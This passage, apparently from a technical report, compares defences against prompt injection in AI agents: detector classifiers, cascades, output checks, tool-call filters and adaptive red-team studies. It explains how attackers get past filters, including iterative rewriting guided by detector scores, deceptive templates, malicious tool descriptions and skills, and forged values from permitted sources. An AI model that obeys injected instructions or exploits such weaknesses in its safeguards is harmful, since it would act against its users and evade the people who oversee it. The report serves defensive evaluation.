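| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A detector's rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo. ProtectAI's classifier, which did well in Rai's test, caught almost no attacks on two of the three sets. At its default threshold, it flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 67% of those from τ-bench. Most of the attacks in Lan and colleagues' test came from BIPIA, which helps explain why Prompt Guard 2 did badly there.

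Training data accounts for some of these differences. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including many complete emails and tables. None contained the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test, but the same generator had produced both sets. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu placed in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing attacks absent from its training data. Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on injections inside documents and tool responses, and Liu found no attacks from the three test sets in the training data examined.

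Many researchers test their own detectors on data they assembled themselves, as Corll, Rai, and Chen and colleagues did. Even careful tests of this kind can favour the researchers' product. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports 99.9% recall on Russian prompt injections, and discloses that at least 27.1% of that test set overlapped the model's training data. The model came third in a comparison with 34 others on 19 groups of tests, and fifth when the researchers removed the three groups they had created themselves.

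Training and test texts from the same source tend to resemble each other, even when no examples are copied between them. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a finding by Fomin that ordinary test splits can inflate a detector's score by up to 8.4 points compared with tests on a dataset not used in training. Independent tests therefore deserve the most weight in a buyer's decision, preferably including one on the company's own emails or documents. All these tests use fixed attacks, so they don't measure how well a filter handles an attacker who keeps adjusting the text until it passes.

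### Most alarms are false

Suppose a company's assistant reads 1,000,000 documents, 100 of which are malicious. The company uses ProtectAI's classifier, which performs as it did in Rai's test, with a recall of 0.888 and a false positive rate of 0.070.

The classifier catches about 89 of the 100 attacks (0.888 × 100). But it also flags 7% of the 999,900 harmless documents, or about 70,000, so staff who opened every flagged document would find roughly one attack per 790 documents. If the filter blocked everything it flagged, the assistant would lose about 70,000 harmless documents that its users might need, and about 11 attacks would still get through.

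These results depend heavily on how rare attacks are. The same classifier has a precision of about 93% on a test set that is half malicious, but only 0.13% here. Improving recall would help little, since even perfect recall would add only 11 true detections. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless document in 11,000. Rai's test had 342 harmless documents and Chen and colleagues' had 9,175 clean pages, too few to measure a rate that low reliably.

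Over about a year, the classifier in a deployed browser agent flagged about 603,000 web pages. Chen and colleagues combined these with a sample of pages that matched pattern rules, removed duplicates, and had three language models vote twice on whether each of the remaining 1,092,957 pages contained an injection. Only 5.3% of the pages received at least four yes votes out of six. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those pages, about nine in ten of its alarms would have been false by this standard.

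Filters raise more false alarms on long documents. Many classifiers can read only a few hundred words at once, so the filter divides a long document into windows and may flag the whole document if any window scores above a threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the document's false positive rate as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the false positive rate for each window and *N* is the number of windows. One 2,000-word document in the study had 402 windows, so a 1% rate per window would become 98% for the document. The real figure is probably lower, because the formula treats the windows as independent and windows from one document tend to be alike. Developers can avoid this problem by using whole documents to set the threshold.

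### Why the user's request matters

An email explaining how to reset a router consists mostly of commands, and so does a prompt injection. If the user has asked for help with the router, the assistant should read the email's commands. A detector that receives only the email can't reliably tell what the commands are for. According to Rai, this is why Prompt-Guard-86M flagged 69% of harmless documents, many of which contained ordinary instructions.

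Rai's own classifier reads the user's request along with the document. To test whether this helps, Rai created 120 pairs of documents that shared a sentence, which was a legitimate instruction in one document and an attack in the other. Rai's classifier judged both documents correctly in 75.0% of pairs, compared with 54.2% for ProtectAI's classifier, 17.5% for pattern rules and 9.2% for Prompt-Guard-86M. ProtectAI's result shows that a classifier can often distinguish an attack from a legitimate instruction by the surrounding text, without the user's request.

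The request made less difference on the full test. When Rai hid it, recall fell only from 0.994 to 0.987, and the false positive rate rose from 0.026 to 0.038. Most of the attacks were recognisable from the document alone, so the request helped mainly in ambiguous cases.

Adding the user's request can also worsen a detector that was not designed to use it. When Liu gave the request to Sheltron, a small classifier, through an input that its documentation did not explain, the false positive rate on harmless τ-bench outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Judges can use the request without special training, but their results may depend on what they are asked. Liu asked them about unwanted actions and tasks, and one judge caught 69% of one group of code attacks but only 1% of injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu did not try other prompts, so the wording may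 not fully explain the difference.

Writing about security is especially difficult for a filter to classify, because an article that quotes an attack contains the same words as the attack. Corll's classifier flagged 51.9% of 2,386 harmless security documents. Raising the threshold reduced this to 12.3%, and Prompt Guard 2 (22M) flagged 21.3%. In a similar test, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the open-source tool LLM Guard caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate. If the email assistant belongs to a security analyst, its filter may block the newsletters the analyst most wants summarised.

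A detector for injected instructions may also miss documents that mislead in other ways. Rai tested the same classifier on 300 passages that contained invented facts but no instructions, and it flagged 0.7% of them. An email that misstates a supplier's bank details could therefore pass an injection filter and end up in the assistant's summary.

### Cheap checks first

A cascade uses a fast detector for most texts and sends doubtful texts to a slower, more capable detector. It needs two thresholds. The system allows a text that scores below the lower threshold, blocks one that scores above the upper, and passes anything in between to the second detector.

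Goehausen and Sousa's product works in two stages, and about 90% of requests need only the first. They estimated a median delay of 53 milliseconds and a mean of 104, with 5% of requests taking 571 milliseconds or longer. These estimates assume servers that are already running and not overloaded. If an assistant summarising an inbox checked twenty emails at once, and each had a 10% chance of needing the slower second stage, at least one would need it about 88% of the time, and the assistant would have to wait for that email.

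A cascade works well only if the first detector is unsure about the texts it gets wrong. Lan and colleagues found that Prompt Guard 2 (86M) was often confident when it was wrong. On average, it gave the attacks it missed only about a 1% probability of being malicious, so a cascade would allow most of them without consulting the second detector. When the researchers paired Prompt Guard 2 with GPT-5.5, they had to send 91.9% of texts to GPT-5.5 before the system missed fewer than 1% of attacks. At that setting, the average check took 3.7 seconds, almost as long as using GPT-5.5 for every text, and the system blocked 41% of harmless texts. Some of those false positives came from the very low threshold the researchers had chosen for GPT-5.5 so that it would miss few attacks.

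The delay also depends on how a company runs the detector. Oblakov and colleagues measured median times between 14 and 243 milliseconds for 15 detectors on the same system, and their own detector took 14 milliseconds in one configuration and 33 in another. Rai's classifier averaged 37 milliseconds per document in batches but took about 300 to 400 for a single request, partly because it writes a short explanation before its verdict. A company can use batches to check stored files overnight, but a user waiting for an answer has to wait for the single-request time.

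### Adding a check on the output

A firewall can also check what the model writes, in case the input check missed something. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how many more jailbreaks this catches. Their system compares each prompt with known jailbreaks and attack strategies, then compares the model's response with earlier responses to successful jailbreaks. On three older models with weak protections of their own, adding the output check raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 93.1% to 93.9%, from 90.9% to 93.1%, and from 92.0% to 94.0%.

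Many of the jailbreaks in those tests might have failed even without a filter, so the researchers separately examined those that had produced harmful responses from the first model. The input check missed 13.7% of these, and the output check caught 15.9% of the ones it missed, so together they caught 88.5%. The input check took 6.8 seconds on average and the output check another 3.6 seconds. Adding the output check therefore increased the delay by more than half and the share of jailbreaks caught by about two percentage points.

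The gain could be different for prompt injection. A successful jailbreak usually puts forbidden material in the answer, where an output filter can look for it, but a successful injection may appear only in a tool call.

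## Filtering what passes between an agent and its tools

A filter between the agent and its tools can clean a tool's result before the agent reads it, and it can edit or stop a tool call before it runs.

### A filter on each side of the tool

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests a design with one filter before each tool runs and another after it. The Minimizer edits the call's arguments to remove private data that the task does not need. The Sanitizer removes suspected instructions from the result. Both are general-purpose language models with a fixed prompt, so a developer can add them to an existing agent without training anything. The design treats the user's request as trusted and every tool result as possibly malicious.

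The agent repeats these steps until it has finished the task:

1. The agent proposes a tool call with its arguments.
2. The Minimizer reads the user's request, the tool's description and the arguments, and returns a reduced set of arguments.
3. The tool runs with the reduced arguments.
4. The Sanitizer reads the user's request and the tool's result, and writes the result out again in the same format without the suspected instructions.
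5. The agent reads the rewritten result and either proposes another call or gives its answer.

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to forward the plumber's quote to the flatmate, and one of the emails it finds contains an injection asking for private messages. The assistant first searches the inbox. If it included the user's home address in the search unnecessarily, the Minimizer would remove the address. The Sanitizer then rewrites the search results, leaving out the injection but keeping the quote. When the assistant calls the send tool, the Minimizer should keep the quote and the flatmate's email address because the task needs both.

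If the Sanitizer misses the injection, the Minimizer may still strip the private messages from the outgoing email. But the Minimizer can only edit tool calls, not block them, so it would probably not stop an injected command to delete a file, which contains no unnecessary data to remove.

An ordinary detector often has to discard a whole email to remove one malicious sentence. The Sanitizer can keep the rest, which is useful when an attacker has added text to a page or thread that the user needs. But the agent then reads a model's copy of the email instead of the original, so an error in copying a price or date could end up in the answer.

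### Four benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the filters on four public benchmarks. One of them, AgentDojo, is the simulated environment described earlier, with separate groups of tasks for office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. Its tasks take up to 18 tool calls, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a version with 949 attack cases, up from 629 in the original.

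In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), the agent splits a task into at least two stages and chooses tools for each one. The attacker wants the agent to call a malicious tool. *InjecAgent* (2024) is a simpler test that gives the model a single prepared tool result containing an attack and checks whether the model obeys. Some attacks harm the user directly, while others steal data.

*τ-bench* (2024) was designed to measure how well agents work, not how secure they are. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) describes how, in τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to help while following the company's rules. Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench. Even an undefended GPT-4o completed only about half of the tasks, so there is little room for a defence that interferes with the agent's work.

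### What the filters stopped, and what they cost in completed tasks

The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent. The detector is ProtectAI's classifier. The tool filter is a language model that starts by selecting the tools a task needs and making the others unavailable. The figures for PromptArmor and for CaMeL, a system that limits what a deceived agent can do, come from their own papers.

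| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor | Not given | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
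| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The detector let some attacks through and halved the ordinary work the agent completed. The Sanitizer let none through and reduced benign utility by about nine percentage points. More detailed results in the same paper list the Sanitizer's benign utility as 67.7%, which would make the reduction about 15 points.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer in place. The Sanitizer had removed something the task needed in two of them, while in the other seven the agent made a mistake even though the information was still there.

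On this test, the Sanitizer alone had already cut attack success to zero, so adding the Minimizer only lowered benign utility, to 58.4%. The Minimizer sometimes changed arguments it should have left alone. In one travel task, the agent asked for the prices of four hotels it had found. The Minimizer could not tell whether those hotels were highly rated, so it replaced them with famous ones such as the Ritz Paris and the Savoy. The Minimizer does help against data theft when it works alone, and a company that handles very sensitive data might accept the lower utility.

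The detector did far worse on τ-bench, where it cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 51.7% to 6.9%. Attack success fell from 56.1% to zero, but apparently mostly because the agent could hardly do anything. In Liu's tests, the same classifier flagged 67% of harmless τ-bench outputs. If a task needs three tool results and each has a one in three chance of passing, all three will pass only about 4% of the time.

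The Sanitizer also stopped every attack on τ-bench. Benign utility rose to 59.1%, and utility under attack was 63.9%. It is unclear why removing malicious text would help an agent when there is none to remove, so the safer conclusion is that the Sanitizer did not noticeably reduce benign utility on τ-bench.

### How far "perfect security" holds

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results do not quite support their abstract's claim that the design achieves "perfect security" on all four benchmarks. On Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer reduced attack success from 68.8% to 16.3%. They attribute the remaining successes to the benchmark, which counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool is harmless. On InjecAgent, 0.3% of the basic attacks still worked with GPT-4o, and 3.0% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

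A more serious limitation of the zeros on AgentDojo and τ-bench is that the attacks were fixed. Debenedetti and colleagues warned when they released AgentDojo that it is "extremely easy to build non-robust defenses that thwart any specific attack".

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also ran a much harder test. They used AgentDojo's Slack tasks and moved to a stronger attack only when the previous one had failed. The first stage was a standard AgentDojo attack. The second used seven deceptive templates. In the third, a language model rewrote the attack over ten rounds, using knowledge of the defence and feedback from it.

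They compared the Sanitizer with PromptArmor, which also uses a language model to find injected text and then deletes the matching passages from the tool's result.

| Defence | Standard attack | Added by templates | Added by adaptive attack | Total attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor's published attack success rate on AgentDojo was below 1%, so its reputation depended heavily on which attacks its makers had tried. Most of its failures came from the templates, before any attacker had adapted to it. The Sanitizer did much better, but the same team designed both it and the templates, so an independent team might find a smaller gap.

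Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe the successes against the Sanitizer as limited, which seems too mild for a system that can read and send someone's email. The 30% is the share of cases in which at least one of several attempts worked, so it overstates the danger of a single malicious message. An outsider would also not normally receive feedback from the filter. But an attacker can send more than one email, and could practise on a copy of a known defence.

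### Flaws in the benchmarks

The high scores also led Bhagwatkar and colleagues to examine the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaced information that the agent needed. In one task, the agent had to pay a bill, but the malicious text had overwritten the amount and the payee, so no agent could complete the task, however well it resisted the attack.

They also objected to how AgentDojo scores some tasks. In one, the agent has to send Alice a summary of an article, and the scoring code checks that she received exactly one new message. If the attack makes the agent also send her a link, the agent gets no credit for the summary. After the researchers changed the scoring and where the injections were placed, GPT-4o's utility under attack with no defence rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

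AgentDojo deliberately used a strict measure of utility under attack, so the scoring change is partly a change of definition. The revised score better measures whether the user's work got done, but the original is closer to what a user would call a good outcome.

Agent Security Bench had a more basic problem because it added the attacker's tool to every stage of the plan after the agent had chosen its tools, then counted the tool's use as a successful attack. In one example, an agent acting as a financial analyst chose a market data tool for the first stage and a portfolio tool for the second, and the benchmark inserted a fraudulent loan tool into both.

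When the researchers let the agent choose freely from a list that still included the malicious tools, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from about 70% to 9.25%. With the Sanitizer, it was 2.6%. The same correction lowered the rate against Llama 3.3 70B only from 62.6% to 52.9%, so the benchmark's original setup did not account for all of the successful attacks.

The benchmark's utility score was unreliable too. Its tools return the same prepared answer whatever the arguments are, and the score depends only on whether the agent called the right tools. Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step. InjecAgent has no utility score, so a filter that blocked everything would look ideal. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers replace both benchmarks with their corrected version of AgentDojo.

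Another gap is that real emails and websites often contain instructions an agent should follow, such as how to confirm a booking. AgentDyn, a benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes such instructions in longer shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. AgentDyn would be a good test for the Sanitizer, which has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request before removing it.

### The Sanitizer's running costs

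Reading and rewriting every tool result takes time. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer more than tripled the time GPT-4o took to run AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, from 511 seconds without a defence to 1,697 seconds. With both filters, the tasks took 2,384 seconds.

They also compared the Sanitizer with CaMeL on the banking and Slack tasks. CaMeL runs the agent's plan in a restricted interpreter, and its overhead has been one of the main objections to it.

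| Measure | No defence | Sanitizer | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per ordinary task | Not given | 27.4 s | 32.8 s |
| Mean time per task under attack | Not given | 27.7 s | 65.0 s |
| Mean input tokens per task | 3,764 | 2,036 | 13,463 |
| Mean output tokens per task | 303 | 1,675 | 1,843 |

The paper's headline result, that the Sanitizer was 2.5 times as fast, comes from tasks under attack, where the total times were 3,348 and 8,417 seconds. On ordinary tasks, which make up nearly all of a real assistant's work, the Sanitizer took only about 17% less time.

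Across AgentDojo as a whole, the Sanitizer's advantage in token counts is mainly on input. Its input count is lower than an undefended agent's, which is strange because an extra model has to read every result. The count may cover only part of the system. The output count makes more sense, because the Sanitizer has to write each result out again.

### Letting through only the data the agent needs

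Another way to clean a tool's result is to extract only the data the agent needs, without trying to identify what is malicious. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* does this with a module called ParseData. Before the agent calls a tool, a language model generates a description of the expected data, including its format and plausible values. After the tool runs, the model extracts the data that fits this description and discards the rest.

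If the email assistant looks up the flatmate in the address book, it needs one email address. The entry may also include a phone number, a birthday and a notes field in which someone has planted an injection. ParseData would return only the email address.

This doesn't work when the user wants a summary of an email, because the assistant needs the whole body. A second module, CheckTool, handles long text by showing it to a language model and checking whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, CheckTool either rejects the text or prompts the model to remove the part that triggered the call.

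On AgentDojo, the two modules together cut the success rate of the strongest of the three fixed attacks tested to nearly zero, but they also substantially reduced benign utility. With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the agent, attack success fell from 29.8% to 0.1%, while benign utility fell from 83.5% to 45.4%. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, attack success fell from 26.5% to 0.5% and benign utility from 61.9% to 48.5%.

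CheckTool caused much of the loss with Qwen3-32B, because the model often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and removed it. It might well remove a plumber's email asking the user to confirm a date, for example. ParseData did much better without CheckTool. When it could read the full conversation, Qwen3-32B kept a benign utility of 72.2%, and attack success averaged less than 1% over the three attacks. For an assistant that mostly looks up addresses, dates and prices, ParseData alone may be the better choice.

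The paper acknowledges that a false value in the right format will pass. If a malicious message supplies a wrong email address for the flatmate, the format is still valid, so the assistant calls the send tool, as the user wanted, but with the attacker's recipient. AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attacker can trigger an unauthorised action, so the near-zero results are weak evidence about this kind of attack.

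### Writing the rules before reading anything

A filter on tool calls can check them against what the task requires, so it does not have to recognise malicious text. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for OpenClaw, an agent framework that runs on the user's own machine. The system writes rules for each task before the agent reads any outside content.

ClawGuard first gives a language model the user's request and asks which commands, files and network addresses the task needs. The user can review and correct the resulting rules. An organisation can add permanent rules, such as a ban on reading stored passwords, which no task can override. Since the model writes the rules before any tool runs, an injection in a web page or an email cannot influence them.

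Ordinary code then checks every tool call. It blocks the call if any part is on a forbidden list and allows it if every part is on a permitted list. Otherwise it prompts the user, and blocks the call if the user doesn't answer in time. ClawGuard also masks passwords and access keys in arguments and results.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models. It stopped almost every attack taken from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, but even without a defence, these attacks succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, and never against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. These fixed attacks are now too weak to distinguish a good defence from a poor one on recent models.

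Attacks hidden in tool descriptions and in skills, which are files of instructions for doing a job, were much more effective. ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks prevented from 62.1% to 89.5% on MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tool descriptions, and from 56.7% to 86.7% on SkillInject, which tests malicious skills.

Some of the remaining skill attacks changed the content of the agent's work without ever producing a suspicious call, for instance by making the agent score something too favourably.

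ClawGuard's effect on ordinary work depended on how often the user was available to approve requests. When the researchers refused every request, agents kept 87.4% of their usual performance on web, operating-system and coding tasks. With up to three approvals per task, they kept 95.1%. Performance fell most on web tasks, where agents kept 78.5% without approvals. ClawGuard increased token use by only about 5%.

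Every request for approval was also refused in the security tests, so they do not show how many attacks would succeed if a hurried user clicked "approve", the setting in which ClawGuard was most useful. ClawGuard's rules also depend on the model that writes them. In a test on suspicious skills from a public collection, the weakest model prevented only 67% of data theft with ClawGuard, compared with 41% without it.

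The rules cover commands, files and network addresses, which leaves another gap for an email assistant. An email to an attacker goes through the same mail service as an email to the flatmate, so the two calls may look the same unless someone adds a rule about recipients.

### Checking each argument

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses what it calls within-tool hijacking, in which the attacker leaves the agent's choice of tool alone but changes a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. It also aims to reduce the number of approval requests, because users accept the vast majority of them.

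Before the agent starts, a language model writes a list of permissions after reading only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. Each permission specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it and where each argument may come from. A sensitive argument must either match a value in the user's request or come from a particular field in a particular tool's result. The agent may choose other arguments freely.

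Ordinary code then checks each proposed call in three ways:

- A permission must exist for the tool and all of its arguments.
- Every sensitive argument must have an allowed value.
- The agent must not have used up the permission.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the user authorises a single payment of $100 to a company called BillPay. ToolFence allows that payment but refuses a payment of $100 to anyone else or a second payment to BillPay. For the plumber's quote, the permission could allow one email, to the flatmate's address in the address book. An injection in the plumber's message could still lead the agent to propose a different address, but the code would reject it.

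If the initial list omits a step that the task turns out to need, ToolFence has a separate language model decide whether to add a permission. This model sees the user's request, the name of the tool and the source of each argument, but not the arguments' proposed values. If it approves the addition, the agent has to propose the call again, and the code checks it as usual.

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with earlier defences and ran PromptArmor and CaMeL themselves. These results are for Alibaba's Qwen3-max. MCPTox tests attacks that use malicious tool descriptions. AgentLAB spreads an attack over many emails, files and search results that the agent reads during a long task.

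| Defence | Benign utility on AgentDojo | Attack success: AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | MCPTox | AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 40.2% | 38.1% | 76.3% |
| PromptArmor | 63.2% | 0.8% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 60.3% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 29.4% |

ToolFence reduced benign utility on AgentDojo by two points, compared with 23 for CaMeL. On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, an undefended agent took 6.3 seconds on average, PromptArmor 9.5, ToolFence 10.3 and CaMeL 81.7. ToolFence was faster than CaMeL mostly because it doesn't need a language model to approve calls that match an existing permission.

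The researchers also tested ToolFence with parts removed, using Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench. Removing the checks on arguments raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0% and improved utility under attack by less than one point. Removing the reviewer hardly changed attack success but reduced utility under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, because the agent could not take legitimate steps that the first list had missed. Having a language model judge every call instead gave an attack success rate of 7.0%, close to ToolFence's, but took twice as long.

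This is good evidence for checking arguments, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using this benchmark, and none of the attacks were adapted to ToolFence. The AgentLAB attacks were refined against a different model and then fixed, but still succeeded in 29.4% of cases with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues explain that an attack spread over several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the task. The reviewer may then grant too broad a permission.

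ToolFence can confirm where a value came from, but not whether it is true. If the user asks the assistant to pay the account named in the plumber's quote, and an attacker has altered the quote, the false account number still comes from the permitted source. In a separate test of 285 unauthorised calls, ToolFence wrongly allowed five, all from one banking task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's.

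## How filters hold up against attackers who adapt

Most of the tests described so far used static attacks, meaning fixed texts written before the test began. A real attacker can send one email, see that nothing happened, and send a different one. Adapting like this can make attacks much more successful, as it did against the Sanitizer, where the success rate rose from zero to 30%.

### What a static test leaves out

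If a filter catches 950 of 1,000 known injections, an attack picked at random from that list has a 5% chance of getting through. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one text that the filter misses, and the filter's recall on the list doesn't measure how long a determined person would take to write one.

Static tests also favour a defence whose training data resembles the test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that this matters more in security than in other uses of machine learning. A model that fits its training examples too closely may still do well on typical new data, but an attacker has good reason to send unusual inputs.

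For more than a decade, researchers have proposed ways to protect image classifiers from pictures altered to fool them, and other researchers have regularly broken these defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language model defences are worse now than tests of image classifier defences were ten years ago. Most of the language model tests use old attack texts or general-purpose attack software that has not been adjusted to the defence.

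In an adaptive test, the tester tailors the attack to the defence. This follows a rule in cryptography, dating back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, of assuming that the opponent knows how the system works. Even an adaptive test can't prove that a defence is secure. If capable testers fail to break it, that is good evidence that it is hard to break, but a better tester may still succeed.

### Twelve defences against determined testers

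In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published adaptive tests of 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They used three kinds of automated attacker, which repeatedly tried a text and used a score of how well it worked to choose the next attempt. They also ran an online competition with over 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best.

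The table gives the automated results for the ten defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore commands in data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore commands in data | 96% |
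| Protect AI's detector | Filter | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and SecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. A buyer who compared these defences using only their static results would have learned almost nothing about how they perform against a persistent attacker.

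Human testers also beat every defence they faced. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON, and they got 123 injections past the filters' strictest setting. These counts don't show how many attempts each success took. On a subset of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. One attacker working alone would probably do worse than hundreds of people with different ideas.

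PIGuard's 71% is the best result among the filters, but PIGuard also flagged a fifth of harmless tool outputs in Liu's tests. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the detectors could not have caught many of the successful texts without flagging far more harmless ones.

The attackers had large computing budgets because the study tested whether anyone could break each defence, not how much computing that would take. Their automated search also received each detector's confidence score along with its verdict, and an outsider emailing a company would normally get neither. But anyone can download Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard or PIGuard and read the scores on their own computer. The 76% success rate against MELON came from an attacker with no knowledge of the defence, so keeping the defence secret would not have prevented those attacks.

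The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues generally tested each one on the benchmark from its original paper, with different tasks and models. Five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL, an alternative to filtering, so they had some stake in the outcome. That is a reason to check their interpretation, but the attacks did succeed.

They still describe detectors as useful because they are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A plausible example is an injection copied unchanged into thousands of phishing emails. A filter on the email assistant may therefore stop most of the malicious messages that arrive in an ordinary week but still fail against an attacker who has targeted this particular user.

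### What repeated attempts do

If an attacker sends *k* malicious emails and each independently succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 1% chance per email, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
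|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Some tasks are much easier to hijack than others, and an average hides the difference. If nine out of ten tasks can't be hijacked and 10% of attempts on the tenth succeed, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will almost certainly have hijacked only the tenth, while the formula applied to the average would give about six hijacked tasks.

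Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, also includes results for the earlier Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 controlled a computer through its graphical interface. Five of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. A user whose work resembled that scenario was at much greater risk than the 0.18% average.

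An attacker who gets useful feedback can raise the chance of success with each attempt, and can resend any text that works. In a public competition in 2025, only a small percentage of attempts on Claude and GPT models succeeded, but those that did worked again at least half the time when the organisers reran them. The average success rate includes the failed attempts made while searching for a working attack, so it greatly understates the danger of an attack that somebody has already found.

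An attacker who doesn't care which users are affected can send the same email to many people. At a success rate of 0.1%, a million emails would compromise 1,000 assistants on average. If all the assistants run the same model behind the same filter, the actual number could be far higher or lower, because an email that works on one is likely to work on others.

A filter that sometimes misses can still help, because, as Anthropic points out, repeated attempts increase an attacker's risk of detection. By the formula, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, but only about 10% if staff notice the flagged emails and block the source after ten. This works only if someone reads the alerts, and the attacker can still switch to a new address.

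### Putting one filter behind another

Suppose a company uses two filters that each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks will pass both (0.1 × 0.1). If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, 10% will pass, and the second filter will add only delay and false alarms.

A company can calculate the share of attacks that get past both filters by multiplying the first filter's miss rate by the share of those missed attacks that the second filter also misses. If the first filter misses 10% of attacks and the second catches half of those, 5% get through. The second filter can help much less than that. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the output check caught only about a sixth of what the input check had missed.

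False alarms also add up across filters. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless emails will together flag up to 2% if either one can block a message.

Similar filters are likely to share blind spots. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard were all trained on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, so running two of them in sequence may give little more protection than running one.

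Even if two filters make independent errors on a fixed test set, they can fail together against an adaptive attacker, who keeps searching until a text passes both. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got past the model and every detector they evaluated, even when several filters were combined. They conclude that adding detectors does not solve the underlying problem. They give no success rate for the combinations, so their study doesn't establish how much extra work a second filter creates for an attacker.

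Filters that inspect different things are more likely to make different errors. Anthropic's "auto mode" checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and uses a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. An email might pass the first check but lead to a dangerous tool call that the classifier blocks.

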